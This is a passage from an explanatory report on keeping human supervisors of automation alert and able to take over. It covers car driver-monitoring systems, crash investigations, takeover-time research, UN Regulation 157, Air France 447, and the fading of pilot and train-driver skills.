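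The opposite mistake, counting an inattentive driver as alert, is more dangerous. According to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, the sensor detected no torque for 34.4% of the last 19 minutes of Autopilot use before the Mountain View crash, so it detected some for about two thirds of that time. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, it had detected torque for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes. The Mountain View driver looks far more compliant by this measure, but he also missed an obvious hazard.

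After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB repeated its request that six carmakers find a better way to monitor drivers' attention than measuring torque on the steering wheel. A torque sensor can't detect where drivers are looking, so someone reading a message with one hand on the wheel can satisfy it.

### Eye-tracking cameras

A camera facing the driver provides that information. In the two Fords, it sat on the steering column and tracked the driver's head and eyes. Looking away from the road for five continuous seconds triggered an alert, but a 0.2-second glance back normally restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds, watching the road only 4% of the time, without ever triggering an alert.

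The San Antonio driver came fairly close to this. He was following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car travelled about 167 metres in that time. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

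The NTSB compares Ford's system with the protocol of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. A car has to meet stricter conditions to earn the top rating.

| | Ford's system in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Counted as distraction at 10 seconds in any 30 |
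| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the upper part of the wheel | Can count as looking at the road | Car must detect it |

The Ford driver in San Antonio looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, well over the European limit. Stricter rules still may not have saved the Honda's driver, because BlueCruise had already warned the Ford driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he soon looked away again.

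The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. The camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a matching car. When he looked straight at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

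Alcohol had also impaired her, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. Ford had designed the camera to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. Even a much better camera would have trouble detecting the daydreaming that Casner and Schooler found in airline pilots, because a driver can look at the road and take in very little.

### Escalating warnings and lockouts

When a sensor flags a driver as inattentive, most systems start with a mild warning and escalate if the driver doesn't respond. BlueCruise shows a message on the display, then sounds a chime, then combines a continuous sound with a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes the car. The version of Autopilot that the 14 IIHS volunteers used ended by slowing the car to a stop and locking the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

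The volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%.

Although escalations fell, the cameras in the car showed that as the weeks passed, drivers looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. They also took their hands off again sooner afterwards. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and what would stop them. IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change in behaviour into attention.

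The study had no group that drove without reminders, so it can't show that the reminders were useless, because attention might have fallen further without them. Fourteen drivers is also a small sample, and the car relied on torque alone.

A companion study followed 29 people for four weeks as they drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the attention reminders partway through the project, and the group that drove after the update was still distracted more than 30% of the time. This may not mean the update failed, because the researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an earlier study of the same system, signs of disengagement became more than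 twice as common within a month. Some drivers may switch these systems on because the road is easy or they want to eat, which would explain part of the gap between assisted and unassisted driving.

Unlike a warning, a lockout takes the automation away for the rest of the trip, which removes the monitoring problem because the driver has to drive. Only four of the 14 Tesla drivers triggered a lockout, but one of them did so 12 times, so lockouts evidently don't deter everyone. They also depend on the same sensors as the warnings. These sensors register only that the driver has responded, and can't distinguish someone who looks up and checks the traffic from someone who nudges the wheel to stop the noise.

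### Leaving some of the steering to the driver

Designers can also give the driver a little more to do. Some level 2 systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. The car then holds its lane less precisely, and the NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that the system is imperfect. Smoother automation may make drivers monitor less well. The NTSB also cites a study in which drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activity with later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with earlier ones from the same manufacturer.

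Mark Young, an inspector at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, makes a similar argument about trains in *Railway automation* (2019). He recommends keeping the person as an active controller until the automation is reliable enough to replace them, even if this means holding the technology back. Doing so would sacrifice some of the benefit that justified the automation, such as running trains closer together. In cars, according to the NTSB, shared steering helps to keep drivers engaged only if the system requires their hands on the wheel. Even then, it cannot detect a driver who has stopped paying attention, so it needs a camera or some other check.

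### Whether level 2 systems prevent crashes

Insurers have looked for a drop in crashes when drivers use level 2 automation and mostly not found one. Crashes could fall even if drivers paid less attention, if the car's steady steering and speed control made up for it.

In an early bulletin, the Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, reported that Nissan's level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, seemed to be preventing crashes, though the institute wanted more research on how. The IIHS then compared Nissans and BMWs that had level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have used the system. Something else about the cars or their owners may therefore explain the difference. BMW's system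 showed no significant advantage over lane departure prevention alone. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

The comparison found no evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that the systems cause crashes. As CleanTechnica (2024) points out, the insurers' claims data do not record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so minor bumps at low speed could hide a real benefit on motorways. The cars were also fairly old (model years 2013 to 2019). The comparison looked only at whether a car had level 2 automation, not at how well the car monitored its driver.

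Raw crash counts are even less informative. US carmakers must report certain level 2 crashes to the government, and Tesla filed about 85% of the reports between July 2021 and December 2025. But Tesla's cars send the company crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum.

### The Autopilot recall and the rules in 2026

The largest test of stronger warnings began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot and concluded that in some circumstances its controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that requires constant supervision.

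The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it made the visual alerts more prominent, made the automatic steering simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from motorways. It also suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. IoT World Today says the suspension follows three or five forced disengagements. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records updates to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99%. This completion rate doesn't show whether drivers watched the road more.

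NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Its letter to Tesla says that tests with the camera obscured found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Fortune (2024) reported this more broadly, as no difference between the old and new warnings. The letter also lists 20 crashes in updated cars, but without the distance those cars had driven, we can't tell whether the update reduced the crash rate.

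Five of the 20 fall under "inadvertent steering override", in which the driver accidentally turns off the automatic steering while the cruise control stays on. An attention monitor is little help in these cases, because the driver may be watching the road but still believe the car is steering.

By late 2026, Europe had gone much further than the United States. Since July, the European Union has required every new car to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether the driver or the automation is steering. The United States had no performance standard for such systems when the NTSB published its BlueCruise report in March. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cameras that add up short glances and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. Ford responded in a statement carried by KTVZ that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment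 failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about the design. Also in March, NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system to a stage that often leads to a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

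### A second pilot

On an airliner, the main safeguard against one pilot's lapse is the other pilot. In a cross-check, one pilot makes an entry or proposes a decision and the other verifies it. Each pilot also watches the other's condition, and is far better than any sensor at noticing closing eyes, sweating or an illogical input and following up with a question.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The resulting report, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on a pilot survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments, using solo periods of 150 minutes. Existing rules let one pilot nap in the seat for at most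 45 minutes.

Several results count against the idea. In 80% of the crews in one experiment, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew noticed the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. That is only one case, but cross-checking is meant to catch this kind of error.

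Rutten and colleagues also looked for a replacement for the second pilot, but found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a person can. In a 1971 study of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who passed out just after a visit would be alone until the next one, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

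More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But the experiment had few participants, and it did not test the hardest case, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that solo cruising is dangerous, and the manufacturers had not shared details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot. Even so, EASA now plans to develop alertness monitoring and other new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews first, and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful there.

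Two pilots can still miss the same thing. Cross-checking works best when only one of them is impaired, but both may be tired on a long night flight. It also works poorly when false information looks plausible to both, such as a wrong position from a fake GPS signal.

### Dead man's handles and vigilance pedals

Trains have had an automatic check on the driver for much longer than cars. The driver must hold down a dead man's handle or pedal while the train is moving, and if they collapse and let go, the train brakes. A slumped body can keep a pedal pressed, so many trains also have a vigilance function. A tone sounds at intervals, and the driver must release and press the pedal again within a few seconds or the brakes come on. On many trains, using another control resets the timer, so a driver who is actively driving hears the tone less often. A driver monitoring ATO has few controls to use,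 so pressing the pedal may be almost the only sign that they are awake.

Answering the tone takes very little attention because the tone is loud, always means the same thing, and calls for the same response whatever is happening outside. Actions that people repeat thousands of times under those conditions tend to become automatic, as with the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel. A driver can therefore answer every tone and still miss a person on the track, who is a far rarer and fainter signal and may appear at any moment.

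The pedal is still useful for its original purpose, which was to deal with a driver who can't respond at all. Rutten and colleagues suggest that a lone pilot might need something similar during cruise, because the pilot can go for long periods without being expected to touch anything.

A driver may also be alert but focused on the wrong thing. Young describes an incident at Llanbadarn in Wales in 2011, when a train ran onto a level crossing with its barriers raised. The driver had been concentrating on the cab display and did not notice the signal showing that the crossing was open to road traffic. A vigilance pedal would not have stopped the train, because the driver was alert.

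### Questions for underloaded drivers

If the tone fails because it requires no thought, one remedy is to give drivers a task that requires some. Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015), in *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, tried this with ten drivers in a training simulator. Each driver made two undemanding trips, and during one of them an experimenter asked, at fixed intervals, questions related to the driving task.

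The drivers reported a higher workload and more alertness after the trip with questions, and they took longer to start feeling sleepy. But Robinson and colleagues found no differences in the objective measures of their driving, which included speed and reactions to track workers and a failed level crossing.

The researchers suggest that the drivers may have compensated for boredom by trying harder on both trips, or that the route was too unfamiliar to be truly monotonous. The training simulator also recorded reaction times more coarsely than they had wanted. With ten drivers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It is also hard to say why the questions helped the drivers feel more alert, because each one was an interruption and some company as well as a mental task. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment has the same ambiguity.

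These drivers were controlling the train themselves, so the result may not apply to someone who only monitors ATO. In either job, a sensible answer shows that the driver is awake and thinking about the railway, but not that they have seen what is on the line ahead. A badly timed question could draw their attention away from the line.

### Artificial threats in baggage screening

Airport security has the same problem in an extreme form, since a screener may look at X-ray images for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the picture, or misses it, the software displays a message saying it was a test.

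This means the screener finds something fairly often, which should counter the tendency Klein and Feltmate describe for people to report fewer signals when signals turn out to be rare. The screener also gets immediate feedback, which helped Mackworth's observers.

It also lets the employer calculate d′ from how many inserted threats a screener finds and how often the same screener stops harmless bags. The employer can then tell whether the screener sees threats less well or has only become reluctant to report them. Railways have no comparable figures for obstacles on the track.

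The method is hard to copy elsewhere. A bag can sit on the belt while the screener learns that the threat was a test, but a driver who reacts to an imaginary person on the track has braked a real train. Inserted signals are easier to use where the monitor works from a screen and a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. Even then, the score covers only the kinds of threat in the software's library, so a screener who has learned to recognise those images can score well and still miss a weapon that looks different.

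## Taking back control at short notice

Keeping a person alert only prepares them for a takeover, when control passes from the machine to the person. A driver taking over has to notice the car's request or that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, do it, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still scanning the road. A driver at SAE level 3 may also need longer to take over than one at level 2, because they may have spent the last half hour reading.

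To understand the situation, a driver needs what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. On a motorway, the driver might need to know that a stopped van blocks the lane and that a car coming up on the left will be alongside in three seconds.

### What the first touch of the controls shows

Most experiments measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual thresholds as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Both are easy to record, but neither shows whether the driver has understood the traffic.

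Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested this last point in *Highly automated driving*, with 118 people in a simulated level 3 car travelling at 110 km/h. Participants read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while their car followed another. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request.

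Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. They had responded in time to miss the obstacle but moved into a lane that was not clear. Braking would have been enough, because eight seconds at 110 km/h is about 244 metres, and a car braking fairly hard, at 4 m/s², stops in 117. A driver could have looked around for four seconds and still stopped just short of the obstacle. Of the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed down a great deal before changing lanes.

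Afterwards, the drivers marked on a diagram which other vehicles they had seen and how fast each was going. Those who avoided a crash scored better, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers chose this scenario because it had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, so 44% is not an estimate of how often real takeovers end in a crash.

Schnebelen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which drivers with a harder secondary task returned their hands to the wheel no later but took over significantly less well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* says research often overlooks the last step, settling the car, and cites a study in which some interfaces made drivers react faster but drive less well.

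### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The most informative results come from experiments that changed one thing and held the rest constant.

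| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
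| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

A longer warning probably helps drivers, even though they take over more slowly when they have more time. They check their mirrors and adjust their position first, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. The longest average takeover time in the data came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Very fast responses tend to occur in emergencies, and several studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

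Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time by a fixed factor. In an urgent situation with an audible request, no traffic nearby and the driver doing a hands-free visual task, the predicted average is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by about 1.26 and traffic by about 1.20, so both together give about 3.25 seconds. The model's estimate of the handheld effect is well below the 1.33 seconds in the table, so the direction of that effect is more certain than its size.

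Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people around 20 with people around 70. Practice mattered more, and most of the experiments tested each driver more than once, so their average times will be shorter than an owner's time in a first real takeover.

Designers have to allow for slow drivers, and the average takeover time can be a poor guide to how long those drivers need. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take far longer. Suppose that individual times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About one driver in 55 would then need more than seven seconds, and one in 370 more than ten. These figures are illustrative, and the real share of very slow drivers may be higher, because the published averages leave out drivers who never responded.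 Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't be used to set a safe amount of notice.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably trained test drivers who were already watching the road, so their speed is a poor guide for anyone designing for a commuter who is watching a film.

Researchers have recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice. Experiments often use seven seconds, but some studies found that drivers still had poor situation awareness after that long. Across the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended notice exceeded the average takeover time by six seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. With too much notice, a driver may see nothing wrong and take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour notice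 that adapts to the driver and the road. The car would have to predict how long the driver will need to take over, which is still a research problem.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for level 3 cars. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's input, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force from January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

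The driver may look away from the road but not sleep. The car must always have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it begins a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. An unfastened seat belt also triggers one, as does a situation the system can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.

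The demand then follows a fixed sequence:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops. The car continues to drive itself.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or simply its own lane.
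4. Once it has stopped, the system stays off until someone restarts the car.

At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Under the regulation, it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, which adds at least 163 metres. The car can therefore travel more than half a kilometre between making a demand that goes unanswered and coming to a stop. For a limit known in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. For something unexpected, it makes the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and if a collision is imminent it has to brake or swerve by itself.

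Under the regulation, if the driver takes hold of the wheel during a demand to take over, the system switches off only after confirming, from the direction of their gaze or head, that they are attentive. Turning the wheel firmly enough overrides the system regardless. Checking gaze or head direction is better than checking only for hands on the wheel, though the Philadelphia crash shows how such a check can fail.

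The one large exception to the ten seconds is a severe failure of the car or the automated system. The minimum risk manoeuvre may then start at once, and the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, two pilots on Air France flight 447 had to take over with no notice. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. Times are in UTC.

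At about 02:02 the captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest. Two co-pilots remained, and the one in the right-hand seat was the pilot flying. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, leaving the computers without reliable speeds. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls. He made large, abrupt movements to correct a roll and also pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. Within about ten seconds the other pilot remarked that they had lost the speeds, but neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

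The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The pilot monitoring saw the climb and told the pilot flying to go back down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to end the climb. The speed on the left-hand display had become valid again after about half a minute, when the original fault was nearly over.

At 02:10:51 the stall warning returned, this time for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back, the opposite of what a stalled aircraft needs. The plane peaked at about 38,000 feet shortly after 02:11 and began to fall.

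The captain returned to the cockpit at about 02:11:40, and neither pilot could tell him what was happening. The aircraft was soon falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised. Holding the nose up had reduced the measured speed so far that the computers rejected it as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. Shortly after 02:12, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, but this made the speed readings valid again and restarted the warning.

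In the minute after 02:13, as the aircraft approached 10,000 feet, both co-pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time. The recording ends at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone on board died.

The pilot noticed the disconnection and had his hand on the control within a couple of seconds, which is an excellent takeover by the usual laboratory measure. But the BEA found that the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

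According to the BEA, the startle effect played a major role in both the first disturbance of the flight path and the pilots' failure to understand it. Startle is the body's involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as an alarm in a quiet cockpit at night. Surprise is the reaction to events that don't fit one's expectations, and it can last much longer. Startle plausibly explains the first rough movements of the stick, but it is a weaker explanation for the four minutes of confusion. That confusion probably owed more to surprise, contradictory instruments, and the pilots' having hardly any practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

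More notice would have made the takeover less startling, but it might not have saved the flight. The crew had over four minutes to respond, far more than any level 3 driver gets, and at least some of their displays were correct for most of that time.

### Whether the machine can make itself safe

A train driver who fails to take over from ATO faces a much smaller danger. The train brakes automatically, as Dressler and colleagues describe. Braking at 0.7 m/s² from 160 km/h, it takes about 63 seconds and 1,400 metres to stop. The signalling system has already reserved that stretch of track and kept other trains out of it, so the train can stop safely without anyone reacting quickly.

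The same distance also limits what automatic braking can do. If someone is standing on the track 500 metres ahead and the train immediately starts braking at that rate, it will still reach them at almost 130 km/h. Even a perfect takeover could not prevent that collision, but a driver who notices the person early can at least sound the horn and reduce the speed of impact.

The demands of a takeover therefore depend less on how many seconds a person gets than on whether the machine can reach a safe state by itself. In a safe state, the machine can wait for help without the danger growing.

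| | Notice given | If nobody responds | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car facing a hazard it has not recognised | None | It drives on | The hazard itself |
| Level 3 car under Regulation 157 | Usually 10 seconds or more | It stops with hazard lights on | It may be standing in a live traffic lane |
| GoA2 train reaching the end of ATO operation | A request to the driver | It brakes to a stop | Passengers may be stuck between stations |
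| Airliner whose autopilot disconnects | An alarm at that moment | Nobody controls its path | It must still be flown and landed |

A slow or absent driver mostly causes delay if the machine can make itself safe. Otherwise, the person has to take over competently within seconds, and the evidence on takeover times suggests that some people won't manage it.

Besides being able to stop, the machine has to detect when it should, which the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes did not do. On Air France 447, the computers correctly detected that their speed readings were unreliable, but they had no equivalent of pulling over.

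A stopped car isn't entirely safe either. A minimum risk manoeuvre might leave a level 3 car standing in a fast lane at night, like the cars the Fords hit. This is presumably why the faster systems must be able to change lanes before stopping.

### The case for and against level 3

Level 3 removes the worst feature of level 2, the need to watch a machine that hardly ever fails. In some countries the law also gives the driver some protection from blame for what the car does while it is driving itself.

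The technical requirements are stricter as well. Regulation 157 requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, unlike Ford's level 2 system. A level 3 car also has to cope with a driver who doesn't respond. Except in the difficult case of a severe failure, the regulation doesn't permit the car to simply stop driving and leave a distracted driver to crash, though critics sometimes describe level 3 that way.

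However, nobody may be watching when the car fails to detect that it has reached its limits. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control, but a rule can't guarantee that engineers have thought of them all. An attentive level 2 driver might catch such a mistake, but a level 3 driver absorbed in an email is very unlikely to. The European glossary also requires a fallback-ready user to respond to evident failures, but this is of limited help because only a very obvious failure would be evident to someone who is reading.

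A takeover can also create a new danger. In the French simulator study, drivers could have avoided every vehicle by stopping, but many swerved into the next lane. A car that could brake to a halt by itself might have done better. It seems wiser to have the car stop itself in emergencies and to reserve takeovers for cases like an approaching exit, where the driver has plenty of time and a mistake does less harm.

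A car that can reliably bring itself to a safe stop is close to level 4 and needs a driver mainly to continue the journey. A driver with ten seconds' notice is a poor substitute for that ability. Level 3 makes most sense on restricted roads where an occasional stop is acceptable but frequent stops would be a nuisance.

Carmakers have been hesitant about level 3. Mercedes-Benz began selling a level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024 with one for slow motorway traffic. Mercedes then paused Drive Pilot in early 2026 when it updated the S-Class. Drivers still have to supervise its newer MB.Drive Assist Pro, which King (2026) describes as a "Level 2++" system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*.

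In autumn 2026, other companies were planning for later models. General Motors will introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ but has given no date for extending it to other vehicles, as Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Volkswagen has begun level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

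Some manufacturers may skip level 3. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A driverless car has no one to respond to a transition demand, so it must always reach a safe state by itself.

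## Which skills fade under automation and how they are kept

A person who takes over from the machine in time must still be able to do the job, perhaps after months of not doing it. Bainbridge expected an expert who only monitors to slip back towards being a novice. Later experiments suggest that some skills fade much more than others.

Four kinds of skill matter here. Hand control is the practised movement that keeps an aircraft on course or stops a train at the right place. Procedural knowledge is knowing the steps of a task and how to work the equipment. Diagnosis means working out from the instruments what has failed, and judgement means deciding what to do about it.

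Pilots who stop flying altogether lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. Their well-learned hand control held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and picturing where the aircraft was. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot can still fly by sight, without passengers, after almost two years away, but may not fly on instruments after more than six months away.

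### What Boeing 747 pilots had kept

Airline pilots still sit at the controls, and could in principle stay in practice by following what the automation does. Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a full simulator, the researchers took away different parts of the automation and scored how well each pilot managed. The co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, did routine tasks when asked but gave no advice.

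The pilots mostly retained their hand-flying skills. During the arrival, they stayed on course almost perfectly with both the autopilot and the flight director off, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised that way. They strayed from their assigned speed and altitude somewhat more often than the autopilot did, but the difference was not significant.

The exception was the quick climb that pilots have to make after abandoning an approach. Pilots who steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle still on were more than 10 knots off their target speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with only 2 of 32 with everything off. Flying with part of the automation on seems to have been harder than flying without it.

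In the navigation test, pilots had to use ground radio beacons instead of the flight management system. None had practised this recently, but all except one still tuned the equipment correctly. They struggled more to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

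To test diagnosis, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults.

| Pilots out of 16 who… | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

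The airspeed fault resembles the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many still followed the faulty instrument. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust, and half of them went on to trigger the warning at least four times.

The researchers sampled pilots' thoughts using the same method as *Thoughts in Flight* and found that those thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management system and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost skills because they had stopped following the flight when the automation was on.

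That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between daydreaming and navigation errors could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. A less careful pilot might also both daydream more and navigate worse. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some of them may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Judgement is harder to assess, because the scoring covered errors and not the quality of decisions.

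### Recent practice counts for more than a long career

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, measured manual control in finer detail. Sixty-six Boeing 737 pilots from one airline flew an instrument approach in a simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Cloud hid the runway at the bottom of the approach, so they had to climb away. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as meeting the airline's desired standard and 22% as weaker but tolerable. All had just passed their official licence check.

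Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month performed better, even after Ebbatson adjusted for total flying hours, which did not predict performance. They held a steadier airspeed on the approach (the correlation was 0.44) and made smaller control movements.

The thesis lists 74 measures of performance, and 12 were significantly related to recent practice. Chance alone would produce about four, so the pattern is probably real, though any single result could be a fluke. The cause is less clear, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

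*Flying the Needles*, a simulator study, compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

The studies set different standards, so this need not contradict the 747 pilots' good hand control. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while the other two studies measured how closely pilots tracked the correct path. Hand control probably gets rougher without practice, but usually not enough to endanger an ordinary flight. Pilots in the 747 simulator had more serious problems with keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults, and steering alone doesn't keep those skills in practice.

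### Manual flying policies and their cost

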